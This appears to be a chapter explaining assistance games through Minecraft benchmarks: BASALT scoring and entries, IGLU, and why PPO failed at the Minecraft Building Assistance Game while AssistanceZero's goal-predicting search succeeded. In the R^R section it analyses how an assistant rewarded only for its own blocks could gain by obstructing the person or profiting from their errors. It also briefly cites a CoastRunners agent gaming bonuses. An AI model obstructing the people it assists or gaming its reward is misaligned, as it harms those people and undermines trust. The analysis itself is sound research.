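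In an assistance game's terms, the goal $\theta$ is the designer's idea of the finished job. On TalkRL, Shah described it as a notion in the designer's head with no formal specification. The designer conveys this idea by recording demonstrations, labelling pictures or choosing between videos. The agent then plays without anyone building beside it or answering its questions, so it learns nothing more about the goal from a person while it works. This is the two-phase arrangement that *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* proved equivalent to reward learning.

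The agents did not need a belief over goals, because an agent for the waterfall task only had to make waterfalls. An agent could pick up some details during the game, such as the style of the village, but it got them from its surroundings and not from a person's actions.

### How comparisons became scores

The organisers recorded videos of every agent in the same new worlds. In each match, a judge who had read the task description watched two agents attempt the task in the same world and chose the better one or declared a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these verdicts into scores. It represents each agent's skill as a bell curve, which it moves up after a win and down after a loss, and further after an unexpected result.

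Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain the last step in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. If an agent's rating on a task is $x$, and the entrants' ratings on that task have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent's score is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

The final score is the average over the four tasks. The floor of 1 on the standard deviation matters when every agent fails in much the same way. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.05, dividing by it would turn a chance lead of 0.1 into a lead of 2 points, but with the floor the lead stays at 0.1.

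Comparing agents works for tasks that no program can score, but the resulting scores show only how an agent did relative to others in its group. Agents that score 0.7 in different years may therefore differ in skill. The method also defines success as whatever the judges prefer. The organisers accepted this for a contest, but noted that in real applications someone would have to check that the judgments match what is actually valuable.

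### 2021: engineering against imitation

The first contest drew 358 people in 37 teams, ten of which submitted agents for all four tasks. The organisers supplied 40 to 80 recordings of human players for each task and a baseline agent trained by behaviour cloning to imitate what players did in each situation. On the waterfall task, the baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny part of what players do.

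| 2021 scores | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS won by breaking each task into stages by hand. The team's paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021), describes the system. The team labelled 81,888 images with tags such as "inside a cave" or "at the top of a mountain" and trained a network to predict the tags. A second network learned from the demonstrations how to walk around. A hand-written program used the tags to choose the next stage and ran fixed scripts for the difficult parts, such as building the pen. The system also kept a map by counting the agent's steps,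 at 0.216 metres per video frame, so the map drifted whenever the agent was stuck against a wall.

Goecks and colleagues tested how much the learning helped by collecting 268 comparisons from seven judges. On a TrueSkill scale where every player starts at 25, the full system scored 25.5, and a version that wandered at random instead of using the learned navigation scored 24.2. Each score had an uncertainty of about 1.4, so the learned navigation may have added little. Pure behaviour cloning scored 20.3 and human players 32.6. On the waterfall task, the judges rated the system slightly above the human recordings (26.5 to 24.4), but that gap is also small next to the uncertainty, and some of the recorded players had not completed the task. On the house task, the system scored 23.8 and the humans 39.1.

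Obsidian, the runner-up, used almost no knowledge of the individual tasks. Its method, inverse Q-learning, learns one function $Q(s,a)$, the same kind of estimate as in ordinary Q-learning, but from demonstrations instead of a known reward. The agent's policy and the reward both follow from it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

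Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. If pouring the water has a value of 5 and the state afterwards has a value of 4, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the reward for pouring is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Training adjusts $Q$ so that this reward is higher for the human players' actions than for the agent's. Older forms of inverse reinforcement learning alternate between estimating a reward and training an agent on it, while this method does both in a single loop.

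Obsidian also gave its network a memory. The agent learned to stay near a finished waterfall and end the game there, while similar agents without a memory tended to wander off. The team changed little between tasks except the available items, the length of training and a few settings.

The final ranking depended heavily on one task. Averaged over the other three, KAIROS scored −0.05 and Obsidian 0.74. Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might well have changed the order of the top three. On TalkRL, Shah said the open rules were useful because they let a partly hand-built system win, so the contest could show how much a designer's own knowledge adds when only performance counts. Nobody made much progress on the house-building task, where all the entries scored nearly the same.

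The third team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from comparisons, as RLHF does, but had no time to collect judgments from people. It generated the comparisons by rule instead: a human's clip beats the agent's, the agent's beats a random player's, and a later clip beats an earlier one. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. A model can predict such preferences by telling good players from bad ones, without learning what makes a waterfall beautiful. None of the top teams used the live human feedback that the rules allowed, so the 2021 contest mainly tested learning from demonstrations and labelled images.

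### 2022: starting from a model that can already play

The second contest drew 63 teams, 446 people and 504 submissions, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*. Entrants could now start from Video PreTraining (VPT), a Minecraft model from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained one network to infer players' key presses and mouse movements from gameplay video, used it to label a large collection of online videos, and then trained VPT to imitate the players. The organisers and OpenAI also released more than 600 hours of demonstrations of the four tasks, along with a baseline that fine-tuned VPT on them.

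All the 2022 agents could find their way around a Minecraft world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and take sensible actions in sequence.

| 2022 scores | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | KAIROS | Two expert humans | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.35 | 2.52, 1.94 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −0.32 | 2.42, 1.94 | −1.29 |
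| Pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.41 | 2.46, 2.52 | −1.14 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.36 | 2.34, 2.28 | −1.16 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.36 | 2.43, 2.17 | −1.35 |

GoUp won with an approach much like the one KAIROS had used to win the year before. A fine-tuned VPT moved the agent, image recognisers trained on about 26,000 labelled pictures detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops, and scripts controlled its other actions. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door, and straightened its view by detecting lines in the image. Its largest leads were on houses and waterfalls, and it came second on caves, where there is nothing to build.

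UniTeam, which did best on caves, did not train a new policy. Its agent used VPT to turn the current scene into a list of numbers, searched the demonstrations for the most similar scene and copied what the player in that demonstration did next. It searched again when the two scenes became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds).

To fix the problem that had stopped the 2021 baseline from pouring water, the voggite team gave rare actions more weight in training. It also marked some of them as triggers, so that emptying the bucket was meant to make the agent start climbing down to take its picture. Ishida (2024), the team's main contributor, reports in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* that the agent made a waterfall in many of its runs and built more consistently than the baseline.

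The KAIROS team returned with a very different method that combined inverse Q-learning with a reward model learned from people's choices between videos of the agent. It won a research prize but scored slightly below the imitation-only baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to learn a reward from preferences, scored −0.38. These results are weak evidence against preference learning, because VPT is a large model that is hard to fine-tune and the rules allowed only four days on one ageing graphics card to train agents for all four tasks. But across the two contests, no team showed that people's comparisons improved an agent beyond what it had learned from demonstrations.

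The judging was more informative in 2022. The organisers recruited workers online, tested their knowledge of Minecraft and asked them to justify every choice, which helped to remove 417 careless answers. The remaining 3,049 comparisons came from 65 people, who declared a draw in 28% to 44% of matches depending on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. The change of judges may explain part of the drop in draws.

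### How far the agents were from human players

In 2022 the winner scored 1.05 points above the baseline and 1.44 points below the weaker of the two human experts. The judges also answered more specific questions about each pair of videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) analyse the answers in *BEDD*, a public collection of 13,928 demonstration videos and all the 2022 comparisons. No learning algorithm beat the humans on any of these questions. On the waterfall task, GoUp came closest to the human players on whether it made a waterfall at all, but it struggled on the other questions, such as whether it chose a good location and took a good picture. It also walked to places where caves were likely but failed to find them, which suggested that its cave detector was the weak part.

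This detail is slow to collect, since each comparison took a judge more than five minutes on average. A developer cannot ask 65 people to repeat their judgments after changing one setting. *BEDD* lets researchers compare a new agent with 17 earlier players without collecting them all again, though its rules still require human judges for the final evaluation.

The strongest recent work skips that step and reports success rates. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two networks. The first is a video model, pretrained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage and then tuned on the BASALT demonstrations, which generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next. The second, initially untrained, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The agent carries out the predicted actions and trains the second network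 on what happened, so the network learns what those actions do even when the attempt fails. Random variation in the actions helps the agent get past points where it would otherwise get stuck. The second network trained on five hours of game time, with no reward and no record of which keys the human players had pressed.

| Task | New method | New method, given players' actions | Best other learned agent | GoUp | Humans |
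|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The other learned agents included models from 2025 that take written instructions. These found caves in 36% to 45% of attempts and failed at every other task. The benchmark has eleven test worlds per task, and the agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so the difference between 36% and 45% is probably a single attempt. The comparison left out large general-purpose models, so it does not show what the best AI systems of 2026 could do on these tasks.

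A success rate also leaves out much of what the judges cared about. GoUp's scripts completed a house in 91% of attempts, nearly as often as people did, but the judges in 2022 scored its houses at 1.11 and the experts' at about 2.3. The task was to build a house that suited its village, and a script that always builds the same way can fail to do that.

### Building from someone else's description

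Another pair of contests came closer to an assistance game by giving the goal to a second player. In IGLU, an Architect sees a target structure and gives instructions to a Builder, who cannot see it and has to build it in a Minecraft-like world. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) report the 2021 results in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*. Builders could be trained with a reward, since a program could compare their blocks with the target. The contest drew 37 participants and 96 submissions. The winning Builder placed blocks largely at random but favoured the colours mentioned in the conversation, and it scored 0.365 for completion, where 1 is a perfect copy. The runner-up, which predicted the whole structure from the text and trained a policy with PPO to build it, scored 0.34. In a separate track, no team beat the organisers' baseline at writing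 the Architect's instructions. Because largely random building beat an attempt to understand the instructions, the scores are a poor measure of how well an agent works out what someone wants.

The Builder also had to work silently from a finished conversation between two people, so it could not ask about anything unclear. When Kiseleva and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing the same game, 126 of the 871 messages, about one in seven, were clarifying questions. The organisers left a Builder that could ask questions for later contests because the task was too difficult. The proposal for the second contest, Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022), *IGLU 2022*, kept the aim of interactive agents and again split the problem into smaller tasks.

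In BASALT and the 2021 IGLU contest, no person was in the world while the agent worked. An agent that built a wall in the wrong place wasted nobody's time, and it never saw anyone tear the wall down, which would have been evidence about the goal. Testing how an agent affects a person's work and learns from their actions requires a game in which the person builds too, such as the Minecraft Building Assistance Game of Laidlaw and colleagues.

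## Why did standard reinforcement learning fail at the Minecraft building game?

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) with goals as varied and structured as people's real preferences, while keeping it feasible for a university lab to train agents on. They first tried PPO, the trial-and-error method that Chan used to train assistants for slot machines. The assistant learned to build faster than people when it could see the plan of the house, but learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

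### The rules of the game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells (1,100 in all), each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Choosing a cell and a block type gives 11,000 placing actions, and there are 1,100 breaking actions. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 actions in total, including 11,000 ways of handing a block to the other player, which are useless in the version they tested because both players have unlimited blocks. Most of the other actions are impossible at any given moment, since players can reach only nearby cells and can't break air.

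In another version, the players must collect their materials. Laidlaw and colleagues chose unlimited blocks to make the assistant's job harder, because an assistant that fetches materials can help without knowing anything about the house.

The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. The assistant sees the blocks, both players' positions and which player last changed each cell. A game ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps. Minecraft is too slow for training, so the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast and can connect to the real game when people want to play.

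The plans come from the 2,586 houses released with *CraftAssist* (2019), a framework for building Minecraft bots that people can talk to. Crowdworkers had 30 minutes to build a house, with no instructions about what kind. MBAG needs a one-block gap around each house, so a plan can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8, and the researchers shrank houses that were up to twice that size to fit. They trained assistants on one set of houses and tested them on another, so memorising plans would not help.

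### How many houses are possible?

A 9 × 8 × 8 space has 576 cells, and ten choices for each cell would give 10⁵⁷⁶ arrangements. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is what ten choices for each of 400 cells would give, but they don't show how they got that number. Almost all of these arrangements are random blocks that don't look like a house.

The houses people build are much more regular. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset*, analysed about 2,500 houses from the same collection effort. On average, blocks filled a quarter of the box around a house. Wood planks made up 20% of all blocks, although the builders had 256 block types available. People placed 68% of blocks right next to the previous one, usually because they were finishing a wall or a roof before moving on.

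Chen and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next block from the building so far, without seeing the finished house. It got both the position and the type right 62.7% of the time. Its perplexity was 3.24, meaning the next block was about as uncertain as a choice among 3.24 equally likely ones. At that rate, a house of 200 blocks would have about 3.24²⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰² likely building sequences. This estimate is crude, partly because shrinking a house removes repeated blocks, which are easy to predict. Despite the enormous number of sequences, an assistant that has seen part of a house could guess much of what comes next.

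### Counting the changes still needed

The reward measures progress towards the plan. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the world in state $s$ into the plan $\theta$. If $s'$ is the state after both players have acted, the reward is

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

The paper's text gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one, but the printed formula reverses the two terms, which would penalize progress.

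Placing the right block lowers the distance by one. Placing a block in a cell that should be empty raises it by one, because someone has to break it. Placing the wrong type of block also raises it by one, because the cell needed one change before and now needs two. Laidlaw and colleagues write in an appendix that the wrong type earns 0, but −1 follows from the definition. The data settings on PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page, which describes the released code, also list −1 for a wrong placement.

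Over a whole game, the intermediate distances cancel, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. An assistant therefore can't collect points by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block, as the agent in CoastRunners did by circling for bonuses. But if a person would eventually finish the house alone, an assistant adds nothing to this total. Helping increases its return only because later rewards are discounted. The discount factor was 0.95 in training, so a correct block is worth about half as much if it comes 14 steps later. The reward doesn't penalize the person's effort, but an assistant saves the person work because two builders finish sooner than one.

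### What PPO achieved

PPO played 256 games in parallel with a simulated person trained to imitate recorded players. After every 64 steps in each game, it updated its network, making an action more likely if the discounted reward that followed was higher than it had predicted and less likely if it was lower. Over 300 rounds, it trained on about 4.9 million steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with new houses. In the table, the person's actions are the blocks they placed or broke, and the assistant's share is the percentage of the house that it built.

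| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Same, with reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Same, with a hint about block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

The first two assistants made no clear difference to the house or the person's actions, because the margins of error are about one percentage point for the house and three for the actions. The best assistant saved the person nine actions out of 200.

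An assistant in a POMDP usually needs memory to keep track of the evidence, so Laidlaw and colleagues were surprised that PPO did slightly better without it. One likely reason is that the grid already records much of the history, because the assistant can see who last changed each cell.

The hint was an extra training signal that pushed the assistant towards the right block type whenever it placed a block in a cell that is filled in the plan. The researchers could provide this signal because the training program has access to the plan, and they phased it out over the first two million steps.

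Laidlaw and colleagues also tested 21 combinations of these and other changes. Only two of the assistants built more than 1% of the house. Another had a share of −14.4%, meaning it did more harm than good, and the house ended up only 62.4% complete, less than the person managed alone. That assistant was trained without PPO's usual entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. In these tests, the assistant with no memory, no hint and reward only for its own actions built 0.0% of the house, but it built 3.5% in the main comparison. The researchers don't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much the change in reward helped by itself.

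PPO could move around and place blocks without trouble. A version trained to build alone with the plan in view completed 96% of the house in five minutes, while human participants averaged 42%. But PPO couldn't learn to help without seeing the plan. Longer training might have improved it, and the comparison with AssistanceZero was not quite even, since AssistanceZero's assistant trained for about 8.2 million steps.

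### How the assistant learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the reward. They did not measure the noise directly, but a rough calculation shows how it could make standard reinforcement learning fail.

An untrained assistant acts more or less at random. If a quarter of the cells around a house should contain a block, and there are nine types of solid block, then a random block in a random cell is right about once in 36 tries, for an average reward of 1/36 − 35/36 ≈ −0.94.

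The assistant also receives the person's rewards. If it places a wrong block just as the person places a correct one, the total is 0, the same as if both had waited. If the person places a correct block in 15% of steps and the discount factor is 0.95, the person's rewards alone would give the discounted total after any action a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is more than the 1 point that the assistant's own action can add or subtract.

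Random guessing loses so much reward that PPO could detect the loss through this noise after about seven examples, counting an effect as detected when its average is twice its standard error. A useful habit, such as extending the row the person is working on, might be right 55% of the time. It would then earn 0.1 on average, and PPO would need about 900 examples to tell that apart from 0. PPO therefore learns that building is bad long before it can learn which kinds of building are good. Once it rarely places a block, it collects few of the examples that would change its estimate.

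Chen's network suggests that an assistant could have made useful guesses, since one that was right 62.7% of the time would earn about 0.25 per block. But that network learned from more than a million recorded steps, each labelled with the right answer. PPO learns only from the rewards that follow its own guesses, and those rewards also depend on the person's actions.

Assistants trained on the shared reward either waited and wandered about or kept placing and breaking the same block. Placing a wrong block and breaking it on the next step lowers the return by only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so training with PPO does little to discourage this. *MindZero* describes the trade-off in its much smaller block task, where an assistant that commits to a goal too early can incur large penalties and one that waits too long is of little help. In the Minecraft game, PPO got stuck producing assistants that waited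 too long.

Laidlaw and colleagues also think that PPO struggles because it has to learn both what the goal is and how to act on it from the same noisy signal. They tried training the network to predict the plan as well, but when they added this to the best PPO assistant, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. The extra training may have taught the network something about houses, but PPO still had to learn how to use that knowledge by trial and error.

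### Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks

In MBAG, the shared reward splits into a part that depends on the person's action and a part that depends on the assistant's:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = R^H(s, a^H; \theta) + R^R(s, a^R; \theta)$$

To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried training PPO on $R^R$ alone. In the useful-habit example, this cuts the number of examples needed from about 900 to about 400. Some noise remains because a guess that is right 55% of the time still loses a point the other 45%.

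An assistant trained on $R^R$, which leaves out the person's rewards, is no longer playing an assistance game, because the two players have different goals. Leaving out those rewards would not change the best assistant policy if the assistant could not affect what the person does or earns, since the person's rewards would then add the same amount on average to every policy. But a builder responds to what the assistant does, so the best policy can change.

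Suppose ten blocks are left to place. The shared reward is 10 whether each player places five or the assistant places all of them. Under $R^R$, the assistant earns 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it gains from keeping the person away from the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that this change of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can act instead.

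$R^R$ would also give the assistant more reward when the person makes more mistakes. Under the shared reward, the assistant loses a point when the person places a wrong block and regains it by removing the block. Under $R^R$, it loses nothing when the person places the block but still gains a point for removing it.

The PPO assistants showed no sign of obstructing the simulated person, who took 200 actions with the first assistant trained this way, the same as when building alone. But these assistants built so little that they could hardly have benefited from obstruction, and an assistant that was better at inferring the plan would have more to gain from it. The 7.2% assistant is therefore the best PPO builder but not a solution to the assistance game, whereas AssistanceZero built 27% of the house while training on the shared reward.

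## How does AssistanceZero plan for a goal it cannot see?

PPO had to learn from one noisy reward both which house the person wanted and how to help build it. AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. A neural network learns to predict the finished house by comparing its predictions with the real plan, which is available during training. A search procedure then uses the predictions to choose the assistant's actions, much as AlphaZero chooses moves in chess.

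### What AlphaZero needs to know

AlphaZero starts from random play and knows only the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore and the estimate to judge the positions where it stops. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network towards the search's choices, and the better network then improves the next search. AlphaZero can therefore examine far fewer positions than older programs. In chess it examined 80,000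 a second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million.

To look ahead in chess, AlphaZero has to calculate the position after each move and who has won when a game ends, both of which the rules determine. It can also predict the opponent's replies with its own network, because both players see the same board and want to win.

In the Minecraft game, the rules determine what a new block does to the grid, but not whether the block belongs there or what the person will do next. Both depend on the hidden plan $\theta$. An exact planner would have to average over every possible plan. For instance, the probability of the person's next action $a^H$ after a history $h$ of states and actions is

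$$P(a^H \mid h) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

and this sum has about 10⁴⁰⁰ terms. AssistanceZero trains a network to output the answer directly.

### Four outputs from one network

The network takes the history so far and has four outputs, which Laidlaw and colleagues call heads:

- The policy head gives the probability of choosing each of the assistant's actions.
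- The value head estimates the total discounted reward from now on.
- The goal head gives, for every cell in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action that the person might take next.

The heads share a body of six blocks of three-dimensional convolutions and two memory layers. The convolutions combine each cell with its neighbours up to two cells away, so information can travel at least twelve cells over the six blocks, and a prediction about one corner of the grid can depend on the opposite corner. The memory layers run separately at each cell.

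The goal head replaces the belief. An exact belief would need a probability for every possible house, but the goal head outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers. That is enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action, because placing or breaking a block changes one cell and its reward depends only on what the plan has in that cell. If $p_k$ is the probability that the plan has block type $k$ there, then

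$$\text{placing } k \text{ in an empty cell is worth } 2p_k - 1, \qquad \text{breaking } k \text{ is worth } 1 - 2p_k$$

If the network gives a cell a 70% chance of holding a wooden plank in the finished house and a 30% chance of being empty, placing a plank there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the chances are instead 45% plank, 35% stone and 20% empty, placing a plank is worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so it is better to hold back even though the cell probably needs a block.

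In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) had already replaced an exact belief with one that a network learns from examples. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. The most thorough version of the search kept 91% of the benefit of searching with the exact belief and used 4.6 times less computation. The version that used the least computation, 35.8 times less than exact search, kept 55%.

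Their network predicts the hidden information piece by piece, so each guess takes the earlier ones into account. AssistanceZero's goal head instead gives separate probabilities for each cell, so it can't represent that certain blocks go together. If a wall is equally likely to have two windows or none, the head gives each window a 50% chance, and a wall sampled from these probabilities would often have one window.

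This matters less than it might seem, because AssistanceZero averages over possible goals at each step rather than sampling a whole house. The average reward for a series of placements depends only on the probabilities for the cells involved. De Peuter and Kaski's day-trip planner, by contrast, picked one possible goal for each simulation and acted as if it were true. When the person places one window, AssistanceZero's network processes the new history and can raise the probability of the other window.

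### One simulation, step by step

Before each of the assistant's actions, the search runs 100 simulations in training and 20 in tests. It builds a tree whose nodes are histories and whose branches are pairs of actions, one by each player. Each simulation starts at the current history, follows branches until it reaches a history not yet in the tree, and adds that history.

**Selection.** At each node $h$, the search picks the assistant's action $a$ with the highest value of

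$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took $a$ at this node, $N(h,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the policy head's probability. The constant $c$, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores. The search rescales $Q$ at each node so that the lowest value found there becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

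Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a node. Nine of them placed a plank. That action has a $Q$ of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5 under the policy head, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.8. One simulation broke a stone, an action with a $Q$ of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0. The next simulation therefore breaks the stone, even though placing the plank has a higher $Q$ so far.

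Because there are over 20,000 actions, the search makes this choice in two stages. It first picks a kind of action, such as placing, breaking or moving up, and then, if necessary, the cell and block type. During training, it also adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of the tree, so it sometimes tries actions to which the policy head gives a low probability.

The search samples the person's action from the probabilities predicted by the human-action head, then uses the rules of the game to calculate the next state. Different simulations may sample different actions at the same point, so one action by the assistant can lead to several nodes.

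**Expected reward.** As in the last section, the reward splits into $R^H$ for the person's action and $R^R$ for the assistant's. If $\hat p$ is the goal head's prediction and $h'$ is the history that includes the two new actions, the search estimates the reward as

$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h') + \sum_{\theta} R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)$$

AssistanceZero estimates the reward for a person's move using the network's prediction after the move, because the move is evidence about the goal. For example, if the network gives a cell a 40% chance of being a plank and the simulated person then places a plank there, the earlier prediction would value the placement at −0.2. But the person can see the plan, so the network may raise the chance to 95% after the move, which makes the placement worth +0.9.

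The assistant's reward uses the prediction made before the move, which is less noisy than the one made after it. Both give the same result on average because the assistant cannot see the plan, so its own actions reveal nothing about it. In the cell with a 70% chance of a plank, suppose that the person's next move has a 20% chance of lowering that probability to 30% and an 80% chance of raising it to 80%. With the later prediction, the estimated reward for placing a plank would be −0.4 in a fifth of simulations and +0.6 in the rest, which averages +0.4. With the earlier prediction, it is +0.4 every time.

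**Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a new history, the network processes it and produces its four outputs for that node.

In the backup step, the search updates $Q$ for every action along the path, using the rewards collected from that action onward and the value head's estimate of the rewards after the path ends. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of 0.4 and 0.2 followed by an estimated value of 3 give 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 3 ≈ 3.3 for the first action.

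After the last simulation, the assistant chooses an action with probability proportional to the action's visit count raised to the power 1.5, so an action with twice as many visits is 2.8 times as likely to be chosen.

The search can assign value to waiting because simulated moves by the person change the network's predictions. Suppose a cell is equally likely to hold a plank or be empty, so placing a plank now is worth 0. The person's next move will raise the probability of a plank to 90% or lower it to 10%. Waiting one step and then placing a plank only in the first case is worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.38. QMDP, the approximation that CLIPS used, assumes that the goal will become known whatever the assistant does, whereas AssistanceZero predicts how much the person's next action will reveal. Its predictions of that action also depend on what the assistant has just done, so the search can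 favour an action partly for the response it is likely to provoke. With at most 100 simulations, the search can't look far ahead, so it relies on the value head to estimate the value of later steps.

### How a correction spreads

Suppose the assistant has placed the plank in the cell that had a 70% chance of being plank in the goal, as part of a row along the top of a wall. The person then breaks the plank next to it. When the network processes the new history, the probabilities for the assistant's cell flip to 30% plank and 70% empty. Breaking the assistant's own plank is now worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the probabilities for the rest of the row have flipped too, the assistant should break the whole row.

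When the player breaks one block, the assistant can therefore remove a whole row, although nobody programmed a rule about corrections. During training, the network saw simulated people break blocks that did not belong, and the plan showed which other blocks were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded an example with a real player in which the assistant had built stone walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped break the others.

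The +0.4 is only the immediate reward. The person would probably have removed the plank eventually, so the assistant's help just makes the correction happen sooner. The value head accounts for this by estimating less future reward when less work remains.

### Training the network

Training alternates between playing and learning. Each round collects 64 steps from each of 256 games, as with PPO, but the assistant chooses its actions by search. The program stores these steps and then adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of error. For step $t$, the loss with Laidlaw's settings is

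$$D\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + 0.01\,\big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - 3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) + \lambda\, D\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each part has its own purpose:

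- The policy term moves the policy head towards the action probabilities that the search produced.
- The value term moves the value head's estimate $\hat V$ towards $G_t$, the discounted reward that the players went on to earn.
- The goal term rewards the goal head for giving high probabilities to the blocks in the real plan.
- The penalty term keeps the goal head close to $\hat p_t(\theta)$, the prediction it made when the assistant played that step. Its weight $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0 to 30 during training.
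- The human-action term rewards the network for giving a high probability to what the simulated person actually did.

The goal term trains the network to predict calibrated probabilities. If a cell is a plank in 70% of the histories that the network can't distinguish, predicting 70% minimizes the average loss. This term also explains much of the advantage over PPO. At every step, the goal head is trained on the correct answer for all 1,100 cells, while PPO learns from only one noisy reward. Once the goal head has learned that a guess is right 55% of the time, the search can use that estimate immediately. The noisy rewards enter AssistanceZero's loss only through the value term, which has a small weight.

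The method needs a person's behaviour only as training data. Its search uses a trained network to predict that behaviour instead of running the human model, so the designer can use any human model that can play the game. But the program needs access to the true goal of every training game.

### Why the goal predictor chased recent houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and the training settings suggest why. The program stores the last 262,144 steps, which is 16 rounds of play, or 1,024 steps from each game. Since a game can last 1,500 steps, the stored data usually covers only a few hundred houses. A network that trains on them repeatedly can learn to recognise each house from its first few blocks and recall the rest, which doesn't help with a new house.

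The penalty discourages this kind of memorising. Suppose that when the assistant played a step, the network gave a cell a 60% chance of being a plank, and the plan does have a plank there. Without the penalty, the loss for that cell keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%, but with $\lambda$ at 30 it is lowest at about 64%. The network can still improve over many houses, but no single house can change its predictions much.

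Without the penalty, the assistant built 18.1% of the house instead of 25.2%, and the simulated person took 167 actions instead of 154. Each percentage has a margin of error of about five points and each action count about ten, so the penalty probably helps, but by an uncertain amount.

### How well the assistant did

Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero on new houses with the same simulated person as PPO.

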